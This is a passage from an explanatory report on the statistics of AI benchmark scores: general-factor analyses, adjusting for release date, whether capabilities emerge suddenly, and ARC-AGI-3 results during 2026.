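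*Factor analysis* is a similar method. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that principal component analysis treats all variation as shared between benchmarks, while factor analysis sets aside the part specific to each one, such as the effect of an awkward answer format. A benchmark's *loading* measures how closely it follows a factor. With only one factor, the squared loading is the share of that benchmark's variation that the factor accounts for. Some studies report a factor's share of all variation, while others report its share of the variation that benchmarks have in common, and the second figure is always at least as high.

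The last step is to compare the components with those from random data, because even unrelated scores will correlate slightly by chance. In *parallel analysis*, the analyst repeatedly shuffles each column of the table, or fills a table of the same size with random numbers. A component counts only if it is larger than nearly all of its random counterparts. An older rule keeps any component that holds more variation than a single benchmark, which can keep too many. When Krakauer analysed nine models on six benchmarks, the second component held as much variation as 1.49 benchmarks, enough to pass the older rule, but about 65% of the shuffled tables had a second component at least that large.

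### What the studies find

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks, where every pair had at least five models in common, and found a median of 0.73. When it sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. (Epoch's notes on the method swap those two figures and count 15 benchmarks, but its conclusion that correlations are "nearly as high" between categories only makes sense in this order.) The gap should be much wider if progress in maths and progress in coding were largely unrelated. Individual correlations are much less reliable than the median, since two unrelated benchmarks with five models in common would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

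Epoch AI's component analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to a plain average of the scores. The second component was only borderline larger than the second component in random data. It had positive weights for tests in which models act as agents, such as working in a simulated company or operating a computer, and negative weights for understanding videos and for the hardest maths. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component may reflect Anthropic's priorities as much as any natural division between skills.

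Those two analyses come from the same organisation but suggest general factors of different sizes. If 17 benchmarks all correlated 0.73 with one another, their first component would account for about 75% of the variation rather than half. The choice of benchmarks, the handling of missing scores and the use of rank correlations in only one analysis could all contribute to the difference.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a fuller table, with scores for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor explained at least 58% of the variation in each. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) examined a larger table with more gaps, covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and found that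 two dimensions captured most of the pattern.

Hardy and colleagues analyzed individual test items instead of total scores. They took more than 4,000 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks, and compared six possible structures. These included a separate ability for each benchmark, a single ability behind all of them, and a general factor plus a specific factor for each benchmark. They preferred the structure with both general and specific factors. When they withheld some answers and predicted them from the rest, it reached an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.90 for a single ability. Six unrelated abilities also reached 0.95 but reproduced the correlations between items less accurately.

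A statistical model with both general and specific factors can represent both broad and concentrated gains. In Hardy and colleagues' data, larger AI models reliably scored higher on the general factor, but size made little difference to most of the specific factors. The main exception was the factor for MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Given their general factor scores, models set up to follow a chat format did far better than expected on the instruction-following benchmark and worse than expected on MuSR, which tests looser kinds of reasoning. A developer could therefore use a particular kind of training to raise a model's score on one benchmark a lot without changing its general factor score.

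Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the items across benchmarks, and their more flexible structures still fitted well. A benchmark's name is therefore only a partial guide to which items go together, as Zhou and colleagues' ratings of item demands also suggested.

### The release-date confound

Later models are better at nearly everything, and this alone can make unrelated skills look connected. Suppose five models come out one year apart, and the trend on each of two tests rises by ten points a year, from 30% to 70%.

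| Model | Maths score | Law score | Maths compared with trend | Law compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 27% | +4 | −3 |
| 2 | 38% | 46% | −2 | +6 |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 58% | 54% | −2 | −6 |
| 5 | 74% | 73% | +4 | +3 |

The maths and law scores have a correlation of 0.93, but the last two columns have a correlation of exactly zero. Model 2 was unusually good at law for its release date, but that doesn't help predict whether it was unusually good at maths.

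The correlation that remains after removing the effect of a third variable is a *partial correlation*. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between two skills, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their correlations with release date, then

partial correlation = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁*r*₂) / √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

If each skill correlates 0.9 with release date and the two share nothing else, they will correlate 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. The top of the fraction is then 0.81 − 0.81, so the partial correlation is zero. If the skills instead correlated 0.90 with each other, the partial correlation would be 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47. The small rise from 0.81 to 0.90 would therefore indicate a moderate connection beyond the date.

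By the same arithmetic, ten benchmarks that each correlated 0.87 with release date, and were otherwise unrelated, would produce a single factor accounting for about 75% of the variation, the figure Haznitrama and colleagues reported. Neither their analysis nor Epoch AI's analyses adjust for date or model size, so they can't show how much of the general factor is progress over time. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem. One of its 17 benchmarks, METR's time horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

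Other studies do adjust for time or model size. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model's score was above or below it. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) adjusted its benchmarks for release date before repeating its factor analysis. Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters (the values a model learns during training) in a study of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks.

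| Study | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | Release date | First factor's share of common variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |

After adjustment, the general factor shrank in all three studies, but most of it remained. Among models of similar age or size, those that are better at one task still tend to be better at others. Krakauer's result comes from only 19 models, though parallel analysis still supported one component. Hardy and colleagues adjusted for size, type of training and who submitted the model, but not for release date. Architecture, their closest measure to model family, accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores, compared with about 9% for who submitted the model.

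The size of the correction depends on what counts as a model. In *One Capability or Many?*, adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share by 14.9 percentage points when each configuration of a model had its own row, and by 24.1 points when each base model had one row. Only the 24.1-point drop reached the minimum the study had set in advance. In the 58 models with known training compute, adjusting for date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by 9.3.

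Adjusting for date can also remove too much. Suppose a single underlying ability drove both maths and law, and developers raised it steadily every year. Release date would then closely track that ability, and adjusting for date would remove most of the evidence for it. The adjusted figure is the right one for choosing between two current models, but the unadjusted figure may be more useful for predicting whether next year's models will be better at both, if developers carry on as before.

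Subtracting a trend can also remove too little. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve over time, as in the worked example of the logistic curve. If an analyst subtracts a straight line, the scores of two unrelated benchmarks with similar curves will deviate from the line in the same places, so the leftovers will correlate. Krakauer's 77% could be slightly too high for this reason. Kearns fitted a logistic curve for each task, which reduces the problem.

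*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same idea to a different shared cause. Language models that do well on test data resembling their training data also tend to do well on unfamiliar data. The study therefore controls for performance on the familiar data before checking whether success on one unfamiliar test set correlates with success on another.

Analysts can also correlate gains instead of scores. For each task, they subtract the log-odds of a developer's previous model from those of its new one, then check whether the releases with unusually large gains in maths also had unusually large gains in law. If releases are about equally far apart, a steady trend adds the same amount to every gain, so it doesn't affect the correlation. This comes closer to testing whether tasks improve together. But each gain contains the measurement errors of two models, so a clear answer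 requires many releases.

### Did the general factor weaken after 2024?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. The evidence is a separate component analysis for each of four periods, using MMLU (academic knowledge), GSM8K (school maths), MATH (competition maths) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
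| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, every skill improved together in 2023 because companies were all building larger models and training them on more data. The companies then began to specialise, above all in reasoning models.

The 64% is weak evidence for that argument, because four models with random scores on four benchmarks would produce a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer calls the apparent second factor in that period suggestive, because four models are too few for parallel analysis. A better comparison adds GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and has seven models in each of the two middle periods. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between those periods, and parallel analysis supported only one component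 in each.

Even that fall might not come from specialisation. Suppose a model's result on each test is the sum of its general ability and something specific to that test, and the specific part has a standard deviation of 1. If general ability has a standard deviation of 3 in the sample, any two tests correlate 0.9, and the first component of four tests accounts for about 93% of the variation. If the next sample contains only models of similar ability, so that general ability has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the first component accounts for about 63%. Both figures fall only because the models are closer together in general ability.

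Something similar could have happened in Krakauer's data. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods, which left less room for models to differ. Separating the two explanations would require harder tests of the same skills and two samples of models with the same spread in general ability.

Krakauer also reports signs of trade-offs between skills. After removing the first component, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the average would be about −0.25 even without trade-offs. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to the first component, what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its general level on some benchmarks has to be below it on others.

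Some pairs of benchmarks still correlated after Krakauer removed the first component. The correlation was 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval. This suggests that harder reasoning tests form one group and tests of more routine step-by-step work form another. But the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was unstable. It was 0.92 in the models from March 2023 to March 2024 and only 0.13 in those from the following six months, with seven models in each period.

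### Why studies find different numbers of factors

Haznitrama and colleagues found one factor in ten benchmarks. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors, including understanding long documents, following instructions and answering questions in specialist fields, in a table of 60 models and 44 tasks. Kearns describes an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors in 29 models and 34 tasks. The number of factors depends on the benchmarks, the models, the scale of the scores and the rule for when to stop adding factors, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

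The rule for deciding how many factors to keep explains part of the gap between one factor and eight. Maimon and colleagues used the older rule of keeping components that explain more variation than a single benchmark, and also required the factors to account for 85% of the variation. The single factor in Haznitrama and colleagues' study accounted for only 75%, so it would not have met that requirement. Maimon and colleagues describe eight as a compromise between statistical support, stability and ease of interpretation, and don't claim it is the only correct number.

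Even parallel analysis doesn't always settle how many dimensions there are. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used it on the results of 591 language models on 12 tests, and it indicated one dimension. But a statistical model with only one factor fitted the correlations poorly, scoring 0.81 on a measure where researchers usually want at least 0.90. Adding a smaller factor for knowledge, reading and writing, and allowing for a few links between individual tests, raised the fit to 0.98, though the first factor was still dominant.

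The results can depend more on the choice of benchmarks than on the statistical method. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of analysis on eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. One factor accounted for only 47% of the variation, two for 69% and three for 77%. The three factors were how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

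One of the eight benchmarks rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Its scores correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on two of the benchmarks that reward refusal, so a model that refuses more of everything gains on those two and loses on this one. An average of all eight would hide that trade-off. The number of factors is also uncertain here. One version of parallel analysis supported three and another supported two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't clearly decide between them. They didn't adjust for release date or model size.

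Tests that measure something unusual can also have little relation to the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models picture puzzles adapted from a human intelligence test. Scores correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, though only six models had taken both. The factor they found reflects the kinds of test that benchmark makers like to build, and if half of the ten benchmarks in their factor analysis had been visual puzzles, they might well have found a second one.

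The result also depends on which models are in the table, because a factor can only reflect skills on which they differ. Adding people can therefore change the result completely. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can represent both.

In August 2026, researchers extended Epoch's index from one ability to four so that they could include people as well as models. The four abilities were solving abstract puzzles, knowing and reasoning about science, carrying out long tasks as an agent, and answering older kinds of benchmark question. This version predicted withheld scores much better than a single scale did. But only 6% of the table of scores was filled in, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as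 good as skilled generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last.

The fourth ability came mainly from old benchmarks that nobody had run on the leading models, so it may reflect when testers used those benchmarks as much as what skills they require. This is a reason for caution about the whole method, because the release-date confound can create extra factors as well as enlarge a general one.

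Changing the scale of the scores can split a factor too. Kearns first analysed plain percentages and found one dominant factor, which held 72% of the common variation. Kearns then converted the scores to something close to log-odds, with a correction for guessing, and adjusted for model size. The largest three factors now held 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns had expected the dominant factor to be a stand-in for model size. But converting the scores without adjusting for size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the new scale must have caused nearly all of the change. An analyst who finds a single factor in percentages should check whether it remains when the scores are converted to log-odds.

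### What a general factor leaves open

Scores on two tasks can be strongly correlated even when one task improves much more than the other. Suppose five successive models score 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in maths, and 40%, 41%, 42%, 43% and 44% in law. The correlation is 1, although the models gained 80 points in maths and only 4 in law, because correlation ignores the size of the gains. In Krakauer's data, MATH and MMLU contributed almost equally to the first component, yet scores on MATH rose by 34 points a year and scores on MMLU by 9. To find out whether a gain is broad, an analyst needs to know how much each task improved as well as how strongly the tasks are correlated.

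A general factor also allows exceptions, and these may be what a particular user cares about. If a benchmark has a loading of 0.76, the factor leaves 42% of the variation in its scores unexplained. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* uses the pattern in its table to predict unmeasured scores, which can save a lot of testing. But the predictions are unreliable for a model whose strengths and weaknesses don't resemble those of any other model in the table. A company that trains a model in a new way would therefore still have to run the tests.

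We also can't tell from the factor alone what causes it. Krakauer borrows a distinction from research on human intelligence, between a general factor that summarises correlations and a general ability that produces them. Suppose one company has a single training method that improves both maths and law, and another runs a separate project for each. Both companies' maths and law scores would rise together, and a factor analysis could give the same result for each company. But if the second company cancelled its law project, its law scores would stop improving while its maths scores kept rising. Epoch regards its Claude component as slight evidence that separate effort matters, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to train a model on one task and measure how its performance on the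 others changes.

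## Testing whether a skill appears suddenly

Two tasks can improve together in many small steps or in one large step, and their correlation doesn't show which. In 2022, several groups reported that language models had gained dozens of skills suddenly as developers made them larger. Researchers later traced some of these jumps to the scoring rule, to chance in training, or to gaps in size between the models tested. Other jumps remained after researchers changed the scoring rule.

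### The first lists of sudden skills

BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, came with two measures of how scores respond to model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formulas. Put the models in order of size and call the change in score from each model to the next a step. Let *R* be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest came from a smaller model than the lowest. Then

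linearity = *R* / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = *R* / √(median of the squared steps)

| Scores of five models, smallest first | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% | 4 | 4 |
| 20%, 21%, 22%, 23%, 60% | 2.2 | 40 |

One large step among small ones raises the mean a lot but barely affects the median, so the second task gets low linearity and high breakthroughness. Analysts should also check the size of the gain, because even a tiny gain can produce high breakthroughness. For example, five models that score 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 1% have infinite breakthroughness because the median step is zero.

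*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that BIG-bench's makers found high breakthroughness in tests of figures of speech, the periodic table and modified arithmetic, but that the leaps disappeared when they gave partial credit.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. On a chart, the score stays near chance up to some model size and then climbs well above it. They sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand.

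| Pattern | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 58 | Simple arithmetic, unit conversion, general knowledge |
| Near chance, then well above it | 67 | Unscrambling words, spotting irony, English proverbs |
| Near chance at every size | 45 | Sudoku, checkmate in one move, abstract grid puzzles |
| Other | 40 | Scores too noisy, unrelated to size, or falling with size |

They found no clear trend in which kinds of task were emergent. Analogies, truthfulness and social reasoning had high shares of emergent tasks. Arithmetic had a low share, although it had supplied some of the earliest examples of emergence. The two early classifications also sometimes disagreed, since Wei and colleagues put the periodic table test in the smooth group.

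Scores on some of the flat tasks have since risen. The grid puzzles came from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on that benchmark in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Suppose an answer takes ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

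| Accuracy per step | Fully correct answers | Average steps right, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 80% | 11% | 8 |
| 95% | 60% | 9.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 9.9 |

When accuracy per step rises from 80% to 99% on a ten-step task, the success rate on whole answers rises by nearly 80 percentage points, while the average number of correct steps rises only from 8 to 9.9.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most reported emergence comes from effects like this. They start from the *loss*, which is high when a model gives the correct next token a low probability and falls smoothly as models grow. A model gets one token right with probability e^(−loss). If mistakes on different tokens are independent, it gets all *L* tokens of an answer right with probability of about e^(−*L* × loss). Schaeffer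 and colleagues acknowledge that the mistakes aren't independent, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

They tested the idea on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Scores jumped when only a perfect answer counted, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance, which small tests can easily miss. For example, a model that gets 60% of steps right on the ten-step task has a 55% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, but would average about six correct answers out of 1,000.

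Across BIG-bench, more than 92% of the jumps that researchers had labelled by hand appeared under one of two scoring rules: exact match, or multiple choice marked right or wrong. That figure would be more convincing alongside the share of all BIG-bench results that use those rules. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a family of Google models. When they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options, the models' jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared. They also created new "emergent" abilities in small image-processing networks just by choosing a scoring rule with a sharp cutoff.

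But partial credit may not match what a user needs. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4,237 + 5,487, which is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. For someone who needs correct sums, the rise from 11% to 90% is real and could be sudden. The partial-credit curve is still useful because it gives advance warning.

Analysts can't get the same warning by converting the final scores to log-odds, so they have to score each step. When accuracy per step rises from 50% to 80%, its log-odds rise by 1.4, but the log-odds of a fully correct answer rise by 4.8.

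### Jumps that survive partial credit

Wei and colleagues had already checked for this problem. On six emergent tasks, the loss improved even among models that still scored near chance. But on three tasks with written answers, the jump appeared under every scoring rule BIG-bench offered, including several that give partial credit. The second result is only moderate evidence against Schaeffer and colleagues, who point out that at least one of those partial-credit rules is nonlinear.

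Stronger evidence comes from testing models repeatedly during training. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar benchmark in Chinese, stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a certain level and then rose. The same pattern appeared when they measured performance with the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer.

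One possible reason is that a model has to learn how multiple-choice questions work before it can show what it knows. Zhao and colleagues think this causes the jumps in MMLU scores. If so, learning one narrow skill could raise scores in all 57 MMLU subjects at once, and the gain would look broad.

Gu and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, the models memorised almost none of them, even when each fact appeared thousands of times in training. Above that share, the models began to memorise them. Model size had a similar threshold. Both thresholds appeared in the loss, so a pass mark can't have created them.

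A total score can also hide progress when scores on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo sorted MMLU's questions into ten levels of difficulty and found that, as models grew, scores on the hardest questions fell before rising, while scores on the easiest rose, dipped and rose again. These changes cancelled out at first, so the total stayed flat until scores in both groups were rising.

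Sun and Wang reached a different conclusion. They studied two sets of open models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569, and found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks. But a smooth curve fitted to thousands of models from different developers could easily hide jumps that occur at a different size in each family. Their result is good evidence about the whole population of models but weaker evidence about any one family.

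Progress inside a model may not match its scores. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually built useful internal features and then suddenly mastered the whole task. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous statistics, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly in the same short period of training, though the loss curve showed no unusual change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, concludes that scoring rules explain some jumps but not all.

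### Training the same model hundreds of times

Researchers usually train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained hundreds of small models at each size and changed only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data.

For the main task, the researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size, varying the number of layers and their width separately. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, because some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and the others mostly failed.

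As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But the share of models that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average score of the successful ones. The main exception was between two and three layers, where highly successful models suddenly appeared. That looks like a real minimum size for the skill, but most models succeeded only at sizes well above it.

To see how this could mislead someone, suppose successful models score 90%, failed ones score 5%, and larger models succeed more often.

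| Model size | Share of models that succeed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% |

The average rises by 17 points each time. But a lab that trains only one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5% to 90%, and a 39% chance of seeing a larger model do worse than a smaller one. Zhao and colleagues found the same variation in a counting task, where one seed produced a sudden jump and another produced an almost straight line.

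Replacing exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, did not remove the two clusters, so the scoring rule can't fully explain them.

They then tested a real language model, the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they reset its last layers to random values 80 times and trained each copy on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, one group of copies stayed near zero and another scored 25% (the chance level) or more. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. A version of the model three times as large consistently reached that level with only 10% MMLU questions.

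In a third experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. A model that has learned the English rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while one that moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" When sentences that favour the English rule reached 10% of the relevant training examples, the average score jumped from near 0% to about 80%, although some models still scored zero. Averaging over many seeds therefore doesn't always produce a smooth curve.

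None of these experiments trained a large model from scratch. They show that chance in training can produce jumps like those reported in 2022, but not how many of those jumps it explains.

### Sudden skills under a smooth loss curve

Many sudden gains can add up to a smooth total, as in the earlier example of pooled subtasks. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to explain why language models' average loss falls steadily. The theory makes three assumptions.

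1. Predicting text takes many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call *quanta*. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it.
2. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and larger models get further down the same list.
3. The usefulness of quanta follows a power law. The *k*th quantum on the list helps with a share of predictions proportional to *k*^−(α+1).

If a model has learned the first *n* quanta, its remaining avoidable loss comes from the quanta it hasn't learned. Their contributions add up to a total proportional to *n*^−α, which falls smoothly as *n* grows. If α is 0.4, the 100th quantum is useful about 630 times less often than the first, so learning it hardly changes the total.

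On this theory, a benchmark's score jumps if the quanta it requires are close together on the list and rises steadily if they are far apart.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that works this way. In each of its 500 subtasks, a small network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 ones and zeros held an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common subtasks. The total loss followed a smooth power law.

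Their evidence from real language is weaker. They measured the loss of seven language models from the Pythia series on about 10 million tokens. Loss on a few tokens fell in a single sudden drop, but on most it improved at several model sizes. They also tried to find the quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens that seemed to rely on the same parts of the smallest model. The theory predicted that the group sizes would follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the match is only rough. They acknowledge that a smooth process might explain language models more simply, and that without repeated training runs some of the sudden drops could be noise.

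Later studies support parts of the theory. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found a suitable power law outside language, in the frequency of board positions when the program AlphaZero plays Connect Four and Pentago. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how fast loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

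*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent, and that the groups found in real models often don't correspond to skills people can recognise. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) addresses the first problem by letting some skills depend on others. In this version, a model tends to learn a skill sooner if it needs the skill often and already has the skills that make that one easy to learn. When a task required two skills, its loss fell in two steps with a plateau between them. In another test with 64 subtasks, the fall in total loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the fall in loss on a typical subtask.

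### Size, dates and missing models

Wei and colleagues define emergence by model size, while most people who talk about sudden progress mean progress over time. The two can give opposite answers. Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Those skills appeared suddenly over time, but size can't explain why, because the PaLM model was smaller than the other two. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. A size threshold therefore applies only to models built and trained in a similar way.

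Wide gaps between models make both kinds of jump look sharper. The table shows the gap between the two largest models in each family that Wei and colleagues examined, except for a set of Anthropic models.

| Family | Parameters | Increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 69 billion to 137 billion | 5 times |
| PaLM | 62 billion to 540 billion | 9 times |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion to 175 billion | 14 times |
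| Gopher | 7 billion to 280 billion | 43 times |
| Chinchilla | 7 billion to 70 billion | 66 times |

Gopher and Chinchilla were two of the main examples of emergence on MMLU. Their smaller models scored near chance and their largest scored well above it, but nobody had tested a model in between.

GPT-3's three-digit addition is one of the best-known jumps. Accuracy was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If the log-odds of a correct answer rose steadily with the logarithm of model size between the last two, models with 25, 50 and 100 billion parameters would have scored about 19%, 39% and 64%. Few people would have called it a jump if the chart had included those three models. But the real curve could also have been much steeper somewhere in the gap, and we can't tell from the published scores.

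Whether the last score is surprising also depends on the scale. A straight line through the first two percentages, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts about 32% for the largest model, so its actual score of 80% looks like a breakthrough. If the line is drawn through log-odds instead, it predicts 99%, and the same score looks disappointing. Two points are too few for a serious forecast, but a claim that a score was unpredictable is clearly incomplete without the method of prediction.

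### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent into simple games without explaining the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no instructions solved all 135 environments, while every leading model tested in March 2026 scored below 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Comparing only these two results makes the skill look sudden, but several models came in between.

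| Model | Standard score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March) | 0.37% | −5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| Anthropic's Fable-class models | about 20% | −1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 0.9 |

The largest step in percentage points was from Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra, but in log-odds it was from Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The series has a breakthroughness of about 9, compared with 7 for a perfectly steady rise over the same number of models. Progress across the industry was extremely fast but took several steps. A customer who used only OpenAI's models would have seen a more sudden change, because the score went from 0.43% to 7.8% to 62.7% in two releases.

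It was also partly predictable. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Alberto extended the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and suggested that models would master the test by the end of the year.

The scoring rule makes the rise look steeper. Each level's score is the number of actions a skilled human took divided by the number the AI took, squared and capped at 100%. An agent that completes a level with five times as many actions as the human scores 4%, one that uses twice as many scores 25%, and one that uses the same number scores 100%. Some of the low early scores could therefore come from agents that completed levels but used many actions, so the share of levels completed would be a useful second measure.

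The setup matters even more. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and the other summarised older material instead of cutting it off. François Chollet, who created the test, accepted such settings because they are available to all users and OpenAI didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3.

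According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one with similar features.

| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard setup for both | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Retained reasoning for both | 38.3% | 99.9% |
| Standard, then retained reasoning | 7.8% | 99.9% |

The last row combines a better model with a better setup, so it exaggerates the jump. Both fairer comparisons still show a very large gain between two successive models.

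Some of the later gains may also be specific to this kind of game. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

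### A procedure for testing a jump

1. Decide whether the claim is about model size, training time or release date, and keep the tools, limits and settings the same for every model. For a claim about size, use models from one family.

2. Score the same outputs in at least two ways, such as fully correct answers and correct steps, or accuracy and the probability given to the right answer. Use enough items to detect rare successes. A model that fails all 100 items could still have a true success rate of about 3%, which on a ten-step task means getting 70% of the steps right.

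3. Fill the gaps between models. For a claim about size, it is reasonable to aim for no more than a doubling of training compute from one model to the next. GPT-3's 14-fold gap would have needed three more models. For a claim about dates, include every major release, and look at each company's models separately as well as at the best score.

4. Plot easy and hard items separately, and look at individual subtasks where there are enough items. This can reveal progress that a flat total hides, or a single skill such as answer format that holds back everything else.

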